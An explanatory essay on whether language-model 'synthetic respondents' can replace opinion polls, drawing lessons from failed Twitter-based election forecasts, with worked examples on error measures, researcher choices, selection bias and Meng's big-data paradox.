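# What the failures of election forecasting from Twitter teach about synthetic survey respondents

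## Polls, tweet counts and simulated respondents

An opinion poll estimates what a large population thinks by questioning a small part of it. Polls are slow and expensive, and since about 2010 researchers and companies have proposed two cheaper substitutes. The first was Twitter, the short-message service now called X. Researchers counted the messages that named each party, or scored their tone, and treated the totals as a measure of public opinion. The second is the large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A researcher describes a person to the model, tells it to answer a survey question as that person would, and repeats this for hundreds or thousands of descriptions. The Twitter forecasts failed when other researchers checked them. Whether that failure counts against the newer method depends on its causes, which are easiest to see by comparing the forecasts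 with an ordinary poll.

### How a poll estimates opinion

The population is everyone whose opinion the pollster wants to know, such as all adults in a country or everyone who will vote next month. In a probability sample, the pollster chooses who is asked, and every member of the population has a known, non-zero chance of being chosen. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026) describes a current example. Recruiters draw home addresses at random from a US Postal Service file that covers 90% to 98% of the population, send a letter to each, and ask for the adult whose birthday comes next. In opt-in polls, people volunteer, often after seeing an advertisement that promises a reward, and nobody knows what chance each person had of taking part.

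Even a perfect random sample differs a little from its population by chance. Statisticians call this difference sampling error, and a poll's margin of error describes its likely size. For a percentage *p* in a simple random sample of *n* people, the margin at the usual 95% level of confidence is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 1,000 respondents and an evenly split question, the margin is 3.1 percentage points, which is the source of the familiar "plus or minus 3". Halving it takes four times as many respondents. The margin on one candidate's lead over another is about twice as wide, because a sample that overstates one candidate's share tends to understate the other's.

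Many of the people a pollster selects never answer. In Pew's survey of August 2026, 92% of the panel members invited took part. But the response rate to the original recruitment surveys was 12%, 74% of those invited to join the panel agreed, and 40% of those who agreed were still active. Multiplied together, these four figures give a cumulative response rate of 3%. If the people who refuse think like the people who answer, the pollster loses only precision. Pew Research Center's *Response rates in telephone surveys have resumed their decline* (2019) cites its own studies from 1997 to 2016, which found little relationship between response rates and accuracy. Nonresponse makes a poll inaccurate when it causes selection bias, the error that arises when being in the data is related to the opinion or behaviour under study. Polls on volunteering have this problem, presumably because people who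 volunteer for charities are also more willing to answer pollsters.

Weighting partly corrects for an unrepresentative sample. Suppose graduates make up 50% of a sample but 40% of the population. The pollster counts each graduate as 0.8 of a person and everyone else as 1.2. If 60% of graduates and 40% of non-graduates favour some measure, the estimate moves from 50% to 48%. Reweighting groups to their known population shares is called poststratification. Pew weights on age, education, race, religion, party affiliation and past vote, among other things. Weighting works only to the extent that, within each group, the people who answered resemble those who did not. Pew Research Center's *Key things to know about U.S. election polling in 2024* (2024) reports that in the Trump era Republicans have become slightly less willing than Democrats to take polls, which probably violates that condition.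 In 2020 the national polls had their largest error in 40 years.

The printed margin of error doesn't account for people who had no chance of selection, people who declined, or people who misunderstood the question or misreported their views. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (2024) describes a fuller measure, the mean square error, which adds the variance of an estimate (its scatter from sample to sample) to the square of its bias. Adding respondents reduces the variance but not the bias. In *Polling Uncertainty, Explained*, Morris compared 10,443 US election polls from 1998 to 2025 with certified results and found that about 23% missed by more than their theoretical margin, instead of the expected 5%. The actual uncertainty was closer to plus or minus 6 than 3. Some of the excess is specific to election polls, because pollsters must also guess who will vote.

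### The appeal of a substitute

About thirty years ago, roughly one in three Americans answered pollsters' calls; fewer than one in fifty do now, according to Straight Arrow News' *Inside America's political polling problem*. Response rates for official surveys are higher but also falling. Brookings' *Why did people stop responding to federal economic surveys?* reports that the response rate for the US Current Population Survey, the source of the unemployment rate, was 64% in November 2025, its lowest in recent history. More refusals mean more calls or letters for each completed interview, which raises the cost. Fortune (2016) reported one pollster's estimate that the cost of a high-quality national telephone survey had risen from $50,000 to at least $70,000 in two years, partly because a legal ruling forced firms to replace their dialling equipment.

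Tweets and model answers both avoid the need to persuade strangers to talk, which has become expensive. Silver Bulletin, an election-forecasting newsletter, wrote in 2026 that the speed and low cost of simulated polls are undeniable, but it doubted their accuracy. Investors have valued Aaru, a company that sells simulated polls, at $1 billion. In March 2026 the news site Axios reported, based on Aaru's findings, that a majority of people trust their doctors and nurses, but it didn't mention that the people were simulated.

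### Reading votes from tweets

To forecast an election from Twitter, researchers first collected tweets, usually all those that named a party or candidate within a set period. They then turned the tweets into numbers, but *I Wanted to Predict Elections with Twitter* (Gayo-Avello, 2012), a survey of the literature, found no agreed way of doing so. Some studies counted tweets and some counted the users who wrote them. Others used sentiment analysis, which automatically scores text as favourable or unfavourable, often by looking up its words in a list of positive and negative terms. Finally, researchers took each party's share of the total as its predicted share of the vote. If 100,000 tweets named three parties, and 46,000 of them named Party A, the forecast for Party A was 46%. A much-cited study of the 2009 German federal election used plain tweet counts and reported an accuracy close to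 that of polls.

Forecasting an election from tweet counts means treating each message as a person, each mention as support, and each Twitter user as a voter.

### Asking a model to answer as someone else

In 2023, Argyle and colleagues proposed silicon sampling. In this method, researchers give a language model many descriptions of people that together match a population, have it answer as each person, and add up the answers. Each set of answers is a synthetic respondent, and the description behind it is a persona.

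The personas come from several sources. Morris (2025), in *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, copied them from 1,500 people who had just taken a survey. One is a 61-year-old white woman in Florida with a bachelor's degree, an income between $50,000 and $75,000, moderate views and a habit of voting independent. This approach requires a human survey first. Sun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Random Silicon Sampling*, drew each trait separately at random from its known distribution in the target group. Their personas therefore had the right proportions of women, churchgoers or Republicans overall, but not necessarily the right number of churchgoing Republican women. Morris, Leff and Enns (2026), in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, started from 1,000 anonymous census records, which preserve such combinations. Census records don't include political information, so the team estimated each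 persona's party, ideology and past vote from about 15,000 earlier interviews.

Next the researcher sends the model a persona, a question and the permitted answers, often shuffling or reversing the order of the answers as a careful pollster would. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, so the researcher can draw one answer at random according to those probabilities or read the probabilities directly. The researcher can also ask the model to state percentages, for instance that this person is 65% likely to approve of the president, 30% likely to disapprove and 5% likely not to know.

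The way answers are drawn from a model can change the result considerably. If a model gives each of 100 identical personas a 70% chance of approving, picking answers at random will yield about 70 approvals, and averaging the probabilities will yield exactly 70. Asking for the most likely answer, as Morris's prompt did, should yield 100, which erases the minority. But *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) notes that a model's next-word probabilities are usually far more concentrated on a few answers than human opinion is, and uses percentages stated by the model instead.

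Finally, the researcher adds up the answers, weighting them if the personas do not already match the population. The researcher has collected no new information about anybody, so the total is not a poll result, even though it looks just like one. Silver Bulletin calls the total a model's prediction of what a poll would find, and points out that a "margin of error" has no meaning for it.

Unlike an ordinary persona, a digital twin copies one particular person. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to each of more than 1,000 Americans for two hours, then gave the model the transcripts and survey answers. The team could compare each twin's answers with those the person went on to give, and could repeat the questions two weeks later to see how consistent people were themselves. A persona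 assembled from census traits can't be checked this way. Commercial usage is looser, and Morris and colleagues call their census-based personas "digital twins" even though none corresponds to anyone they interviewed. Results from twins also still depend on who is in the sample, and Park and colleagues recruited their participants from an opt-in panel with demographic quotas.

### Measuring a miss

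Suppose three parties won 40%, 35% and 25% of the vote, and a tweet count and a silicon sample had produced the invented forecasts below.

| | Party A | Party B | Party C | MAE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | 40 | 35 | 25 | | |
| Tweet count | 46 | 32 | 22 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Silicon sample | 46 | 29 | 25 | 4.0 | 4.9 |

The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the misses, ignoring their sign. The tweet count missed by 6, 3 and 3 points, so its MAE is 12/3 = 4. The silicon sample missed by 6, 6 and 0 points, so its MAE is also 4. The root-mean-square error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared miss, which is √(54/3) = 4.2 for the tweet count and √(72/3) = 4.9 for the silicon sample. The silicon sample has the higher RMSE because squaring gives large misses more weight.

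Both measures need careful reading. Add two tiny parties that the tweet count gets exactly right, and its MAE falls from 4.0 to 2.4 with no improvement on the parties that matter. Both forecasts also name the right winner, while at least doubling Party A's real lead of 5 points. And it makes a difference whether an error refers to a share or to a lead. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports an RMSE of 8.3 points for synthetic data across 14 races, against 6.4 for polling averages, but on the margin between two parties, where every error is double the error in either party's share. (Verasight, which also published both of Morris's studies of synthetic samples, sells surveys of human beings.)

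### The argument by analogy

The reason to study the Twitter episode at all is an argument with three premises.

1. The Twitter forecasts failed for identifiable reasons. Researchers made choices after they knew the result, the data left people out, tweets measured something other than voting intention, the forecasts faced weak baselines, and hardly anyone issued a forecast before the vote.
2. Synthetic respondents share some of these faults.
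3. The tests that exposed the faults do not depend on the source of the data, and work as well on a language model as on a pile of tweets.

It follows that synthetic respondents should pass those tests before anyone relies on them.

Most of the support for the opening premise comes from Gayo-Avello's survey. He objected that studies compared their results with chance, when the baseline, a simple prediction that a new method must beat, could have been that the incumbent would win, which would have done well. He had not found a single paper that predicted a future result. All of them were back-casts, which compute "predictions" after the outcome is known, whereas a forward test fixes both the method and the prediction in advance. When he applied methods like those in the published successes to the 2008 US presidential election, the results showed Obama winning every state, including Texas.

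Synthetic respondents may share some of these faults and not others. This is an empirical question, and there is already some evidence. Aaru and the consultancy EY published two cases in which simulation came closer than a survey to a real-world benchmark, but Silver Bulletin noted that neither involved a prediction made ahead of time. Smith and colleagues at Pew Research Center (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, found that surveys built on digital twins estimated public opinion poorly, especially for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

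Ben Warner, co-founder of the simulation company Electric Twin, told Silver Bulletin that academics' failure to make the method work does not show that a better-funded system cannot. He is right, and his point is compatible with the conclusion that such systems need to be tested, since a good one could pass.

The analogy is also imperfect because a language model will answer any question, whereas tweets exist only on subjects that people chose to write about. This is very convenient, but it removes a warning sign, since researchers can see when they have few tweets on a subject. When Morris asked about a little-discussed proposal to limit local zoning rules, 29% of the human respondents and none of the synthetic ones said they did not know.

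The researcher can also choose the personas. Twitter analysts had to guess a user's sex from a first name and could do nothing about people who never tweeted, but a silicon sample can include the right number of retired farmers, for example. The answers the model generates for those farmers still depend on its training text, and on how much of that text is by or about farmers.

The last difference is that the model has been trained on many polls. Morris and colleagues observe that pollsters have published thousands of results on Donald Trump alone, and a model can draw on them in a way that no tweet count could. This helps on familiar questions, but it also undermines the easiest test of the method, because a model may reproduce an old result from its training data, a problem known as training-data leakage. Morris cites a 2024 study in which a language model matched the state-by-state results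 of the 2020 presidential election with a correlation above 0.9, but those results had been published years before the study.

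## Choices made after the result is known

A researcher who tests a method on a past election already knows the outcome, as the language model may too. The researcher has to decide which data to collect, how to clean them and how to turn them into percentages, and can see which decisions bring the estimate closer to the actual result. Methodologists call these decisions researcher degrees of freedom, meaning defensible choices that change a study's findings and that a researcher can make after seeing them. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, recalls a warning that Simmons and colleagues gave psychologists in 2011, that undisclosed freedom of this kind "allows presenting anything as significant".

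A researcher can make choices that depend on the result without being dishonest or running more than one analysis. Suppose a tweet count gives an absurd forecast. The researcher looks for the cause, finds that an automated account has posted thousands of messages about one party, and removes it. Removing the account is good practice, but if the forecast had come out right, the researcher would not have looked for a problem and the account would still be in the data.

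### The German election of 2009

*Predicting Elections with Twitter* (Tumasjan, Sprenger and colleagues, 2010) made tweet counting popular. The team studied Germany's federal election of 27 September 2009, using 104,003 tweets posted between 13 August and 19 September. They searched for the names of the six parties then in the federal parliament and some of their leading politicians. The parties ranked in the same order by tweets as by votes, and their tweet shares differed from their vote shares by an average of 1.65 percentage points (the MAE). The team concluded that tweet counts come close to traditional polls.

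In *Why the Pirate Party Won the German Election of 2009*, Jungherr, Jürgens and Schoen (2012) repeated the exercise with tweets they had collected during the campaign. The original paper did not explain exactly how the data were gathered. Over the same dates, the new collection contained 178,825 party mentions, compared with 102,666 in the original. The parties' shares of mentions were still similar in the two collections, and the MAE was slightly lower, at 1.51.

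Then they added a seventh party, the Pirate Party, which had an enthusiastic following online. It received 34.8% of the mentions and 2.1% of the votes, so the method would have predicted that it would win the election. The MAE rose above 9 points, partly because of the Pirates' own error and partly because shares must add up to 100, so the Pirates' surplus of almost 33 points came out of the other six parties' shares. The Christian Democrats, who won 28.4% of the vote, fell from 28.6% of mentions to 18.6%.

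Jungherr and colleagues also moved the dates, this time leaving the Pirates out.

| Tweets counted | MAE (points) |
|---|---|
| 13 August to 19 September (the original period) | 1.51 |
| 20 August to 19 September | 1.62 |
| 27 August to 19 September | 1.82 |
| 3 to 19 September | 1.90 |
| 10 to 19 September | 2.17 |
| 17 to 19 September | 3.34 |
| 13 August to 27 September (election day) | 2.13 |

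The original period is the most accurate of the seven, but that doesn't show that anyone searched for it, because most of the alternatives are shorter stretches of the same tweets, and three days of tweets should be noisier than five weeks. The last row is harder to explain. It adds eight days of data from the end of the campaign, which should improve a measure of voting intention but instead raised the error by 40%. *A meta-analysis of state-of-the-art electoral prediction from Twitter data* (Gayo-Avello, 2012) found that collection periods in this literature ran from one week to three years, and that every study except the original German one collected tweets until the eve of the vote.

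People knew largely from polls that the Pirates were too small to matter. Judged by tweets alone, they were not a small party. If a researcher drops a party because polls put it at 2%, the forecast for that party comes from the polls. So does much of the accuracy for the other parties, whose predicted shares rise closer to their results once the Pirates are removed. A method that needs a poll to identify which of its results to ignore cannot replace the poll. Jungherr and colleagues argue that it can hardly complement polls either, since it is not an independent source.

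Tumasjan and colleagues did choose parties by a rule that needed no poll, counting only those already in parliament, though their list of politicians came from a polling institute's weekly survey of politicians' popularity. They gave no reason for the party rule, and it implies a forecast of zero for any party outside parliament, however popular. According to Gayo-Avello, everyone who repeated the method on other elections also dropped the minor parties, so the repetitions that succeeded do not show that the method works with those parties included.

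Tumasjan, Sprenger and colleagues (2012) replied in the same journal, in *Where There is a Sea There are Pirates*, that their data and analyses supported their conclusions well. By Gayo-Avello's account, they also said that Twitter should complement polls, not replace them, and that the forecast had not been their main finding. He did not find this compelling, and pointed out that the title of their original paper included the phrase "predicting elections with Twitter".

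His verdict is a little harsh on one point, because the original paper had already suggested that Twitter may complement polls. But the paper had also called Twitter a valid indicator of political opinion. That claim is wrong if a third of all party mentions go to a party with 2% of the vote, even when Twitter is used alongside polls.

Tumasjan, Sprenger and colleagues (2011) had made a better argument in *Election forecasts with Twitter*, a longer version of the study. They conceded that Twitter users did not represent the electorate, but argued that an unrepresentative group can still forecast accurately if something combines what its members know, as prices do in a financial market. They suggested that followers and retweets might do this on Twitter. They added that prediction markets work as well with play money as with real money, so it may not matter that Twitter users have no financial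 stake. Some method built on this idea might work. But traders in both kinds of market bet on who will win, whereas people who tweet about a party are often just supporting it, and a plain count of tweets does not distinguish predictions from support.

Researchers could also choose between methods. Gayo-Avello tabulates six US Senate races of 2010 that he, Metaxas and Mustafaraj had forecast in two ways, by counting tweets and by scoring their tone. Counting picked the winner in Nevada, California and Kentucky, and scoring did so in Massachusetts, Colorado and Kentucky. Each method was therefore right in three of the six races, the number expected from coin tosses. A researcher who chose the better method for each race after seeing the results would have been right in five.

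### More choices, at a lower price

A researcher building a silicon sample has more to decide than one counting tweets. The researcher chooses a model, its version and the date on which to run it, then words the prompt and decides which traits to list for the persona and in what order. Most models also have a temperature setting, which controls how often they pick words other than the most probable one. The researcher also chooses the order of the answer options and whether to ask the questions one at a time or all together. Afterwards, the researcher decides how to interpret the reply, whether to rescale it, and what to do when the model refuses to answer.

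Just four kinds of choice gave Cummins 252 combinations. Cummins ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort and five others at four temperatures, which made 28 combinations. Cummins also varied the amount of information about each person and the way the questions were grouped, with three options for each, which made 28 × 3 × 3 = 252.

Human surveys leave room for choice too, and pollsters have known for decades that the wording and order of questions affect the answers. But a pollster who dislikes a result has to pay for another survey, whereas a researcher can rerun a synthetic one many times for little money. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to simulate all 2,012 Singaporean respondents to the World Values Survey, 30 times each. In the cheaper of their two set-ups, the 60,360 sets of answers cost about $302,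 or about $10 per complete sample.

Cummins's first experiment shows how much results can vary with the set-up. It simulated 85 people who had completed two questionnaires, one on whether people generally get what they deserve and one on gut feelings towards Black and white Americans. Among the real people, the correlation between the two scores was 0.26. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.) Of the 252 set-ups, 232 produced usable answers, and their correlations ran from −0.40 to 0.78. A researcher who expected a strong link, no link or a reversed one could have found a set-up that gave the expected result.

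With only 85 people, some of this spread would appear among humans as well. When Cummins repeatedly split the real people into two halves, the correlation in one half typically missed the correlation in the other by 0.24, while the silicon samples typically missed by 0.26. The problem is that researchers can choose among so many set-ups. On average, fewer than half of the set-ups came closer than the other human half did, but in 99.7% of the splits at least one of them did. The seven set-ups that did best also gave the model little or no information about the person, which a persona is meant to supply.

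The second experiment revisited a well-known success. In 2023, Argyle and colleagues had GPT-3 predict one answer for each respondent from that person's other answers, then compared the associations among 11 survey items in the human and simulated data. The two sets of associations had a correlation of 0.72. Cummins repeated the task for 500 respondents with 66 set-ups. Among the 53 that gave enough usable answers, the correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58. Argyle and colleagues may have chosen well, but a team that made other reasonable choices could have reported a failure.

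A researcher can't look up the right set-up in earlier work, either. The best set-up in the second experiment used GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1.5 with a full description of each person. The same combination was only at the 27th percentile for accuracy in the first experiment.

Cummins also tried choosing the best set-up on half of the people and testing it on the other half. With the 85 people, the chosen set-up's error rose from 0.003 on the first half to 0.381 on the second. With the 500, the chosen set-up's score fell only from 0.88 to 0.80. Choosing the best set-up is therefore much less risky when there is plenty of human data to check against, but collecting that data removes much of the saving from using synthetic respondents.

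### Which choices matter

Studies that vary one choice at a time differ on how much each choice, such as temperature, matters. Cummins's most accurate set-up, at a temperature of 1, gave a correlation of 0.24. The same set-up gave 0.17 at a temperature of 0, 0.00 at 0.5 and −0.18 at 1.5. These figures vary too irregularly to look like an effect of temperature alone. In *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026), complete samples from GPT, Gemini and Grok differed only a little between temperatures of 0.2 and 1.0.

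*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tested five models at six temperature settings, but two of the models stayed at a fixed temperature throughout, so their six results could differ only by chance. The results for two of the other three models varied no more than that. With 30 simulated people per setting, the test could have missed a modest effect of temperature, but the choice of model, the amount of information in the persona and the way of presenting the questions clearly mattered more. A researcher hunting for a good result could still find one by trying several settings, whether temperature has a real effect or the results just vary from run to run.

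The evidence on how much prompt wording matters is also mixed. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) reports that small changes to a general instruction, which told the model to be a consistent respondent, made little difference. The model already had half of each person's answers, which probably left less for the wording to influence. But *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026) describes personas whose answers shift systematically between prompts that mean the same thing. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) found that presentation choices that should be irrelevant changed the predictions, in one case moving a small model's accuracy on a US survey from 58.7% to 60.6%. Larger models were not less affected overall. A change of about two points is small, but it matters if a method beats a simple baseline by only two points.

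The answer format also matters. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), a model simulated people's attitudes to retirement on a scale from 0 to 100. The answers formed a smooth distribution when the model could give any number. They bunched around a few values when it had to choose from 0, 10, 20 and so on. The average was too low in both cases.

Researchers often make such choices by habit. Lam and colleagues found that asking all the questions at once was faster and cheaper than asking them one at a time, and reproduced the human data better. Yet 66 of the 75 silicon-sampling preprints they reviewed asked the questions one at a time, and few if any explained why. Lam and colleagues suspect that many teams simply followed Argyle and colleagues.

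Even large, careful studies leave other choices untested. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) covers 15 questions in 28 countries, but always presents the persona's traits and the permitted answers in the same order. It lists this as a limitation and cites Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner on how the order and labels of the answers can affect what a model picks. Keeping the order fixed makes comparisons within the study fair, but a different order might have led to different conclusions.

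The model can also change. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) notes that companies change deployed models without announcing it, and that studies usually report one version of each model. Bisbee and colleagues, for example, got different results from the same prompt a few months apart. Researchers therefore also choose the date of a run, though they seldom think of it as a choice.

### How often luck is enough

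Suppose a company wants to show that its simulated poll would have predicted last month's election. It tries every combination of five models, three prompts, two lists of persona traits, two temperatures and two answer orders, for a total of 120 specifications. Suppose none of them has any real predictive ability, and each has a 5% chance of landing within a percentage point of the result by luck.

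If the specifications are independent, the chance that at least one of the 120 succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹²⁰, or about 99.8%, and on average six do. The company can publish any that succeed and give a sensible reason for every choice in it. At the price Lam and colleagues paid, running all 120 would cost about $1,200.

Real specifications are not independent. Two prompts sent to the same model draw on the same training, so their errors tend to go in the same direction. A rough way to allow for this is to estimate how many independent attempts the 120 are equivalent to.

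| If results differ only between... | Independent attempts | Chance of at least one lucky match |
|---|---|---|
| nothing (all 120 move together) | 1 | 5% |
| models | 5 | 23% |
| models and prompts | 15 | 54% |
| models, prompts and trait lists | 30 | 79% |
| all 120 specifications | 120 | 99.8% |

Correlation between specifications makes at least one lucky match less likely, but with 15 independent attempts the chance is still above half. The average number of matches is six in every row, but correlation makes them cluster. When all 120 specifications move together, there is a 95% chance that none matches the result and a 5% chance that all do. If a company reports that every version of its simulation agreed with the outcome, the agreement may reflect a single piece of luck.

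### Averaging over prompts and models

If no single specification deserves much trust, one remedy is to run many and average their results. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* lists this among the established ways of handling sensitivity to wording. Cummins's first experiment offers weak support for it. The individual set-ups ranged from −0.40 to 0.78, and their average of 0.21 was close to the human figure of 0.26, but with 85 people the human figure is uncertain by about 0.2 in either direction.

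Averaging reduces only the errors that differ between specifications. Suppose each specification's error has a part *b* shared by all of them and a separate part with standard deviation *s*. If the separate parts are independent, the root-mean-square error of an average over *k* specifications is √(*b*² + *s*²/*k*). With *b* = 4 points and *s* = 6 points, a single specification has an error of 7.2 points and the average of 120 has an error of 4.0 points, which adding more prompts cannot bring below 4.

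Different ways of asking a question sometimes produce the same error. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, both answer formats gave an average that was too low, so combining them would not have corrected the error. Lam and colleagues found that their simulated Singaporeans differed from one another less than real Singaporeans did, however the questions were asked.

O'Connor and colleagues, who scored the tone of tweets in 2010, had a similar hope. They knew that their method misread many tweets, but expected the errors to cancel out over a large number. Gayo-Avello tested a similar method on people who had announced their vote on Twitter in the 2008 US presidential election. It was correct for 88.8% of the people it classed as Obama voters, but for only 17.7% of those it classed as McCain voters. Errors this lopsided do not cancel out, and collecting more tweets reduces the random variation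 in the total but not the bias.

Averaging also lets the researcher choose which models and prompts to include after seeing which ones help. In the German case, averaging over all seven periods would have settled the argument about dates, but the Pirates would still have been missing from all of them. An average protects against selection only if the researcher fixes the list of specifications before seeing the result, ideally in a public pre-registration.

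## Who is missing from the data, and why more data does not help

Even if a forecaster pre-registered every detail of a tweet count, the count would cover only people who tweet. Those people differ from the people who vote, and collecting more of their tweets does not reduce the difference.

### From voters to tweets

Selection takes place at three points. Only some voters use Twitter; in 2009 about 11% of Americans did, according to a survey that Gayo-Avello cites. Only some users write about politics. A few of them write far more than the rest, so a plain count of tweets counts their opinions many times.

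In *Online and Social Media Data As an Imperfect Continuous Panel Survey*, Diaz, Gamon and colleagues (2016) measured all three for the 2012 US presidential election. The team, at Microsoft Research, had every English-language tweet from 1 August to election day that named Barack Obama or Mitt Romney. They could infer a user's sex from the first name for 58% of profiles.

| Group | Share who were women |
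|---|---|
| Voters | 54% |
| All Twitter users | 64% |
| People who tweeted about politics | 43% |
| Election tweets, counted one by one | 36% |

The figure for all Twitter users comes from earlier research, so comparisons with it are rough. Still, a forecaster who corrected for the make-up of Twitter as a whole would have given women less weight, when correcting the election tweets required giving them more.

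The top 1% of users wrote 40% of the tweets about the election, and the top 10% wrote 70%. When Diaz and colleagues counted each user only once a day, men's share of the activity in the last weeks of the campaign fell from 68% to 63%. Counting people instead of tweets is therefore worth doing, but it still leaves out voters who never mentioned the election.

### Correcting for age

Weighting is the standard remedy, and Gayo-Avello tried it on the 2008 presidential election. He collected tweets that named the candidates between 1 June and 3 November, kept those he could trace to a county, and assigned each user a vote by scoring the tone of their tweets. The state estimates, which had Obama winning even Texas, missed the actual vote shares by an average of 13.10 points.

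Gayo-Avello matched users' full names and counties against public records to find their ages. This worked for about 2,500 people, most of them between 18 and 44. He then weighted the age groups by their turnout in the 2004 election, which reduced the average error to 11.61 points. He called this a significant improvement, and it suggests the age skew mattered, but the weighting removed only about a ninth of the error.

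Age weighting could not have achieved much more, because it can move a forecast only as far as the young and the old disagree. In 2012, according to exit polls that Diaz and colleagues quote, Obama won 60% of voters under 30 and 44% of those aged 65 and over. Given that 16-point gap, moving 30% of the total weight from the youngest group to the oldest lowers his share by less than 5 points. The rest of the error in 2008 probably arose because young people who tweet about politics differ from those who do not, and because the scoring of tone was wrong about most of the users it classed as McCain voters.

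### Weights that go out of date

Diaz and colleagues also found that the people tweeting about the election changed from day to day. On the day of the first televised debate, discussion of the candidates rose about tenfold and men's share of it fell by 8 points. More than half of that day's activity came from people who had not posted about the election before. Events could also make the crowd less representative. The Mountain states, home to 7% of voters, supplied 6.6% of the tweets in late summer but about 5% during the party conventions.

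Fixed weights cannot adjust for such changes. Suppose that 55% of women's tweets and 45% of men's favour Obama, and that women write 36% of the tweets on an ordinary day. A researcher weights women up to their 54% share of the electorate and estimates Obama's support at 50.4%. On the day of the debate, women write 44% of the tweets. With the same weights, the estimate rises to 51.2%, although nobody has changed their mind. A shift of 0.8 points is large enough to attract attention. *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling* (Cerina and Duch, 2023) reports that the Republican share in national polling averages stayed within a range of 1.6 points in the last month of the 2020 campaign.

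Diaz and colleagues propose recalculating the weights continuously. That would fix the problem in the example above, because a researcher can at least guess a user's sex, but it would not correct for differences the researcher can't see. Someone who tweets about politics only on debate nights may care less about it, and hold weaker views, than someone of the same age, sex and region who tweets about it regularly.

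### How a small skew cancels a large sample

Enthusiasts for social media data often point to its size. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, worked out exactly how much size is worth. For any dataset, however the researcher obtained it, the gap between the average opinion in the data and the average in the population is

error = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × *σ*

Here *f* is the fraction of the population in the data, and *σ* is the standard deviation of the opinion, which measures how much people differ. *ρ*, which Meng calls the data defect correlation, is the correlation across the whole population between holding the opinion and being in the data. If people with one view are more likely to be in the data, *ρ* is not zero.

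The formula holds by algebra alone. The error equals the covariance between inclusion and opinion, divided by *f*. That covariance is the correlation between the two multiplied by their standard deviations. Inclusion is 1 for people in the data and 0 for everyone else, so its standard deviation is √(*f*(1 − *f*)). Dividing that by *f* gives the middle term.

Suppose 130 million people vote, split evenly between candidates A and B, and a dataset contains the preferences of 2 million of them. Then (1 − *f*)/*f* is 128/2 = 64, and its square root is 8. For an even split, *σ* is 0.5. If *ρ* is 0.02, the error is 0.02 × 8 × 0.5 = 0.08, and the data show A at 58% instead of 50%.

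In this example, a correlation of only 0.02 means that the data include 1.78% of A's voters and 1.29% of B's. Nobody would notice that difference from the dataset alone, but it produces an error of 8 points. A random sample of *n* people has a typical error of 0.5/√*n*, which is 8 points when *n* is about 39, so this sample of 2 million is no more accurate than a random sample of about 39. The usual formula for the margin of error, which assumes random sampling, would give plus or minus 0.07 points.

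If the researcher keeps collecting until the dataset holds 4 million people, in the same proportions as before, A is still at 58% and the error is still 8 points. The dataset is still only as accurate as a random sample of 39 people. (In the identity, the middle term falls from 8 to 5.6, but *ρ* rises from 0.02 to about 0.029.) Only the printed margin of error improves, to 0.05 points. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves".

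A dataset that includes everybody has no selection error, but with *ρ* at 0.02, data on half of the 130 million voters would still miss by a full point, a typical error for a random sample of 2,500. A 2021 post on a statistics blog, *unrepresentative big surveys*, explains why people expect more from size. They see that data on 99% of a population must be nearly right even if the selection was somewhat biased, and wrongly conclude that getting closer to 99% must steadily improve the estimate.

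Meng applied the identity to a large academic survey of the 2016 US election and estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between voting for Donald Trump and saying so in the survey. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, would be as accurate as a random sample of about 400. He also found that the survey's estimates tended to fall further outside their margins of error in states with more voters. This follows from the identity, because for a given *ρ* the ratio of the error to that of a random sample of the same size grows with the square root of the population.

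Random sampling works because it keeps *ρ* close to zero, typically around 1/√*N* for a population of *N* people. For 130 million voters that is 0.00009, less than a two-hundredth of the value in the example. Without random sampling, a researcher cannot calculate *ρ* from the data, because it depends on people missing from the data. Meng could estimate it for 2016 only because the election results were known by then. A forecaster can use the identity to explain why a large dataset failed, but not to correct the next one.

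### Who writes the training text, and who shapes the answers

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, much of it from the internet. They then train it further on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own answers by paid workers or by other models that apply written rules.

Each kind of selection on Twitter has a counterpart in the training text. Many people publish nothing online. Those who publish write about some subjects and not others, and prolific writers supply more of the words. Developers select again when they filter the text for quality. Later training has no equivalent on Twitter, because it lets a small number of raters and employees influence the answers a model gives on behalf of everybody.

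*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared the answers of nine language models of the time with those of 60 US demographic groups on 1,498 questions from Pew's American Trends Panel. The gap between the models and most groups was about as wide as the one between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. Models given only the first stage of training came closest to people with lower incomes and moderate views, while models trained further on human ratings came closer to liberal, well-educated and wealthier people. OpenAI's raters at the time were mostly young and had college degrees, which fits that shift but does not prove that they caused it. All the models represented people over 65 and widowed people poorly. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group helped somewhat, but the groups it had represented worst were generally still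 represented less well than others.

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, by Durmus and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, compared one model's answers with surveys from many countries. By default, the answers most resembled opinion in the United States and some European and South American countries. When the researchers asked the model how someone from a particular country would answer, its answers moved towards that country's opinions but sometimes reflected cultural stereotypes. Translating the questions did not reliably bring the answers closer to the views of that language's speakers.

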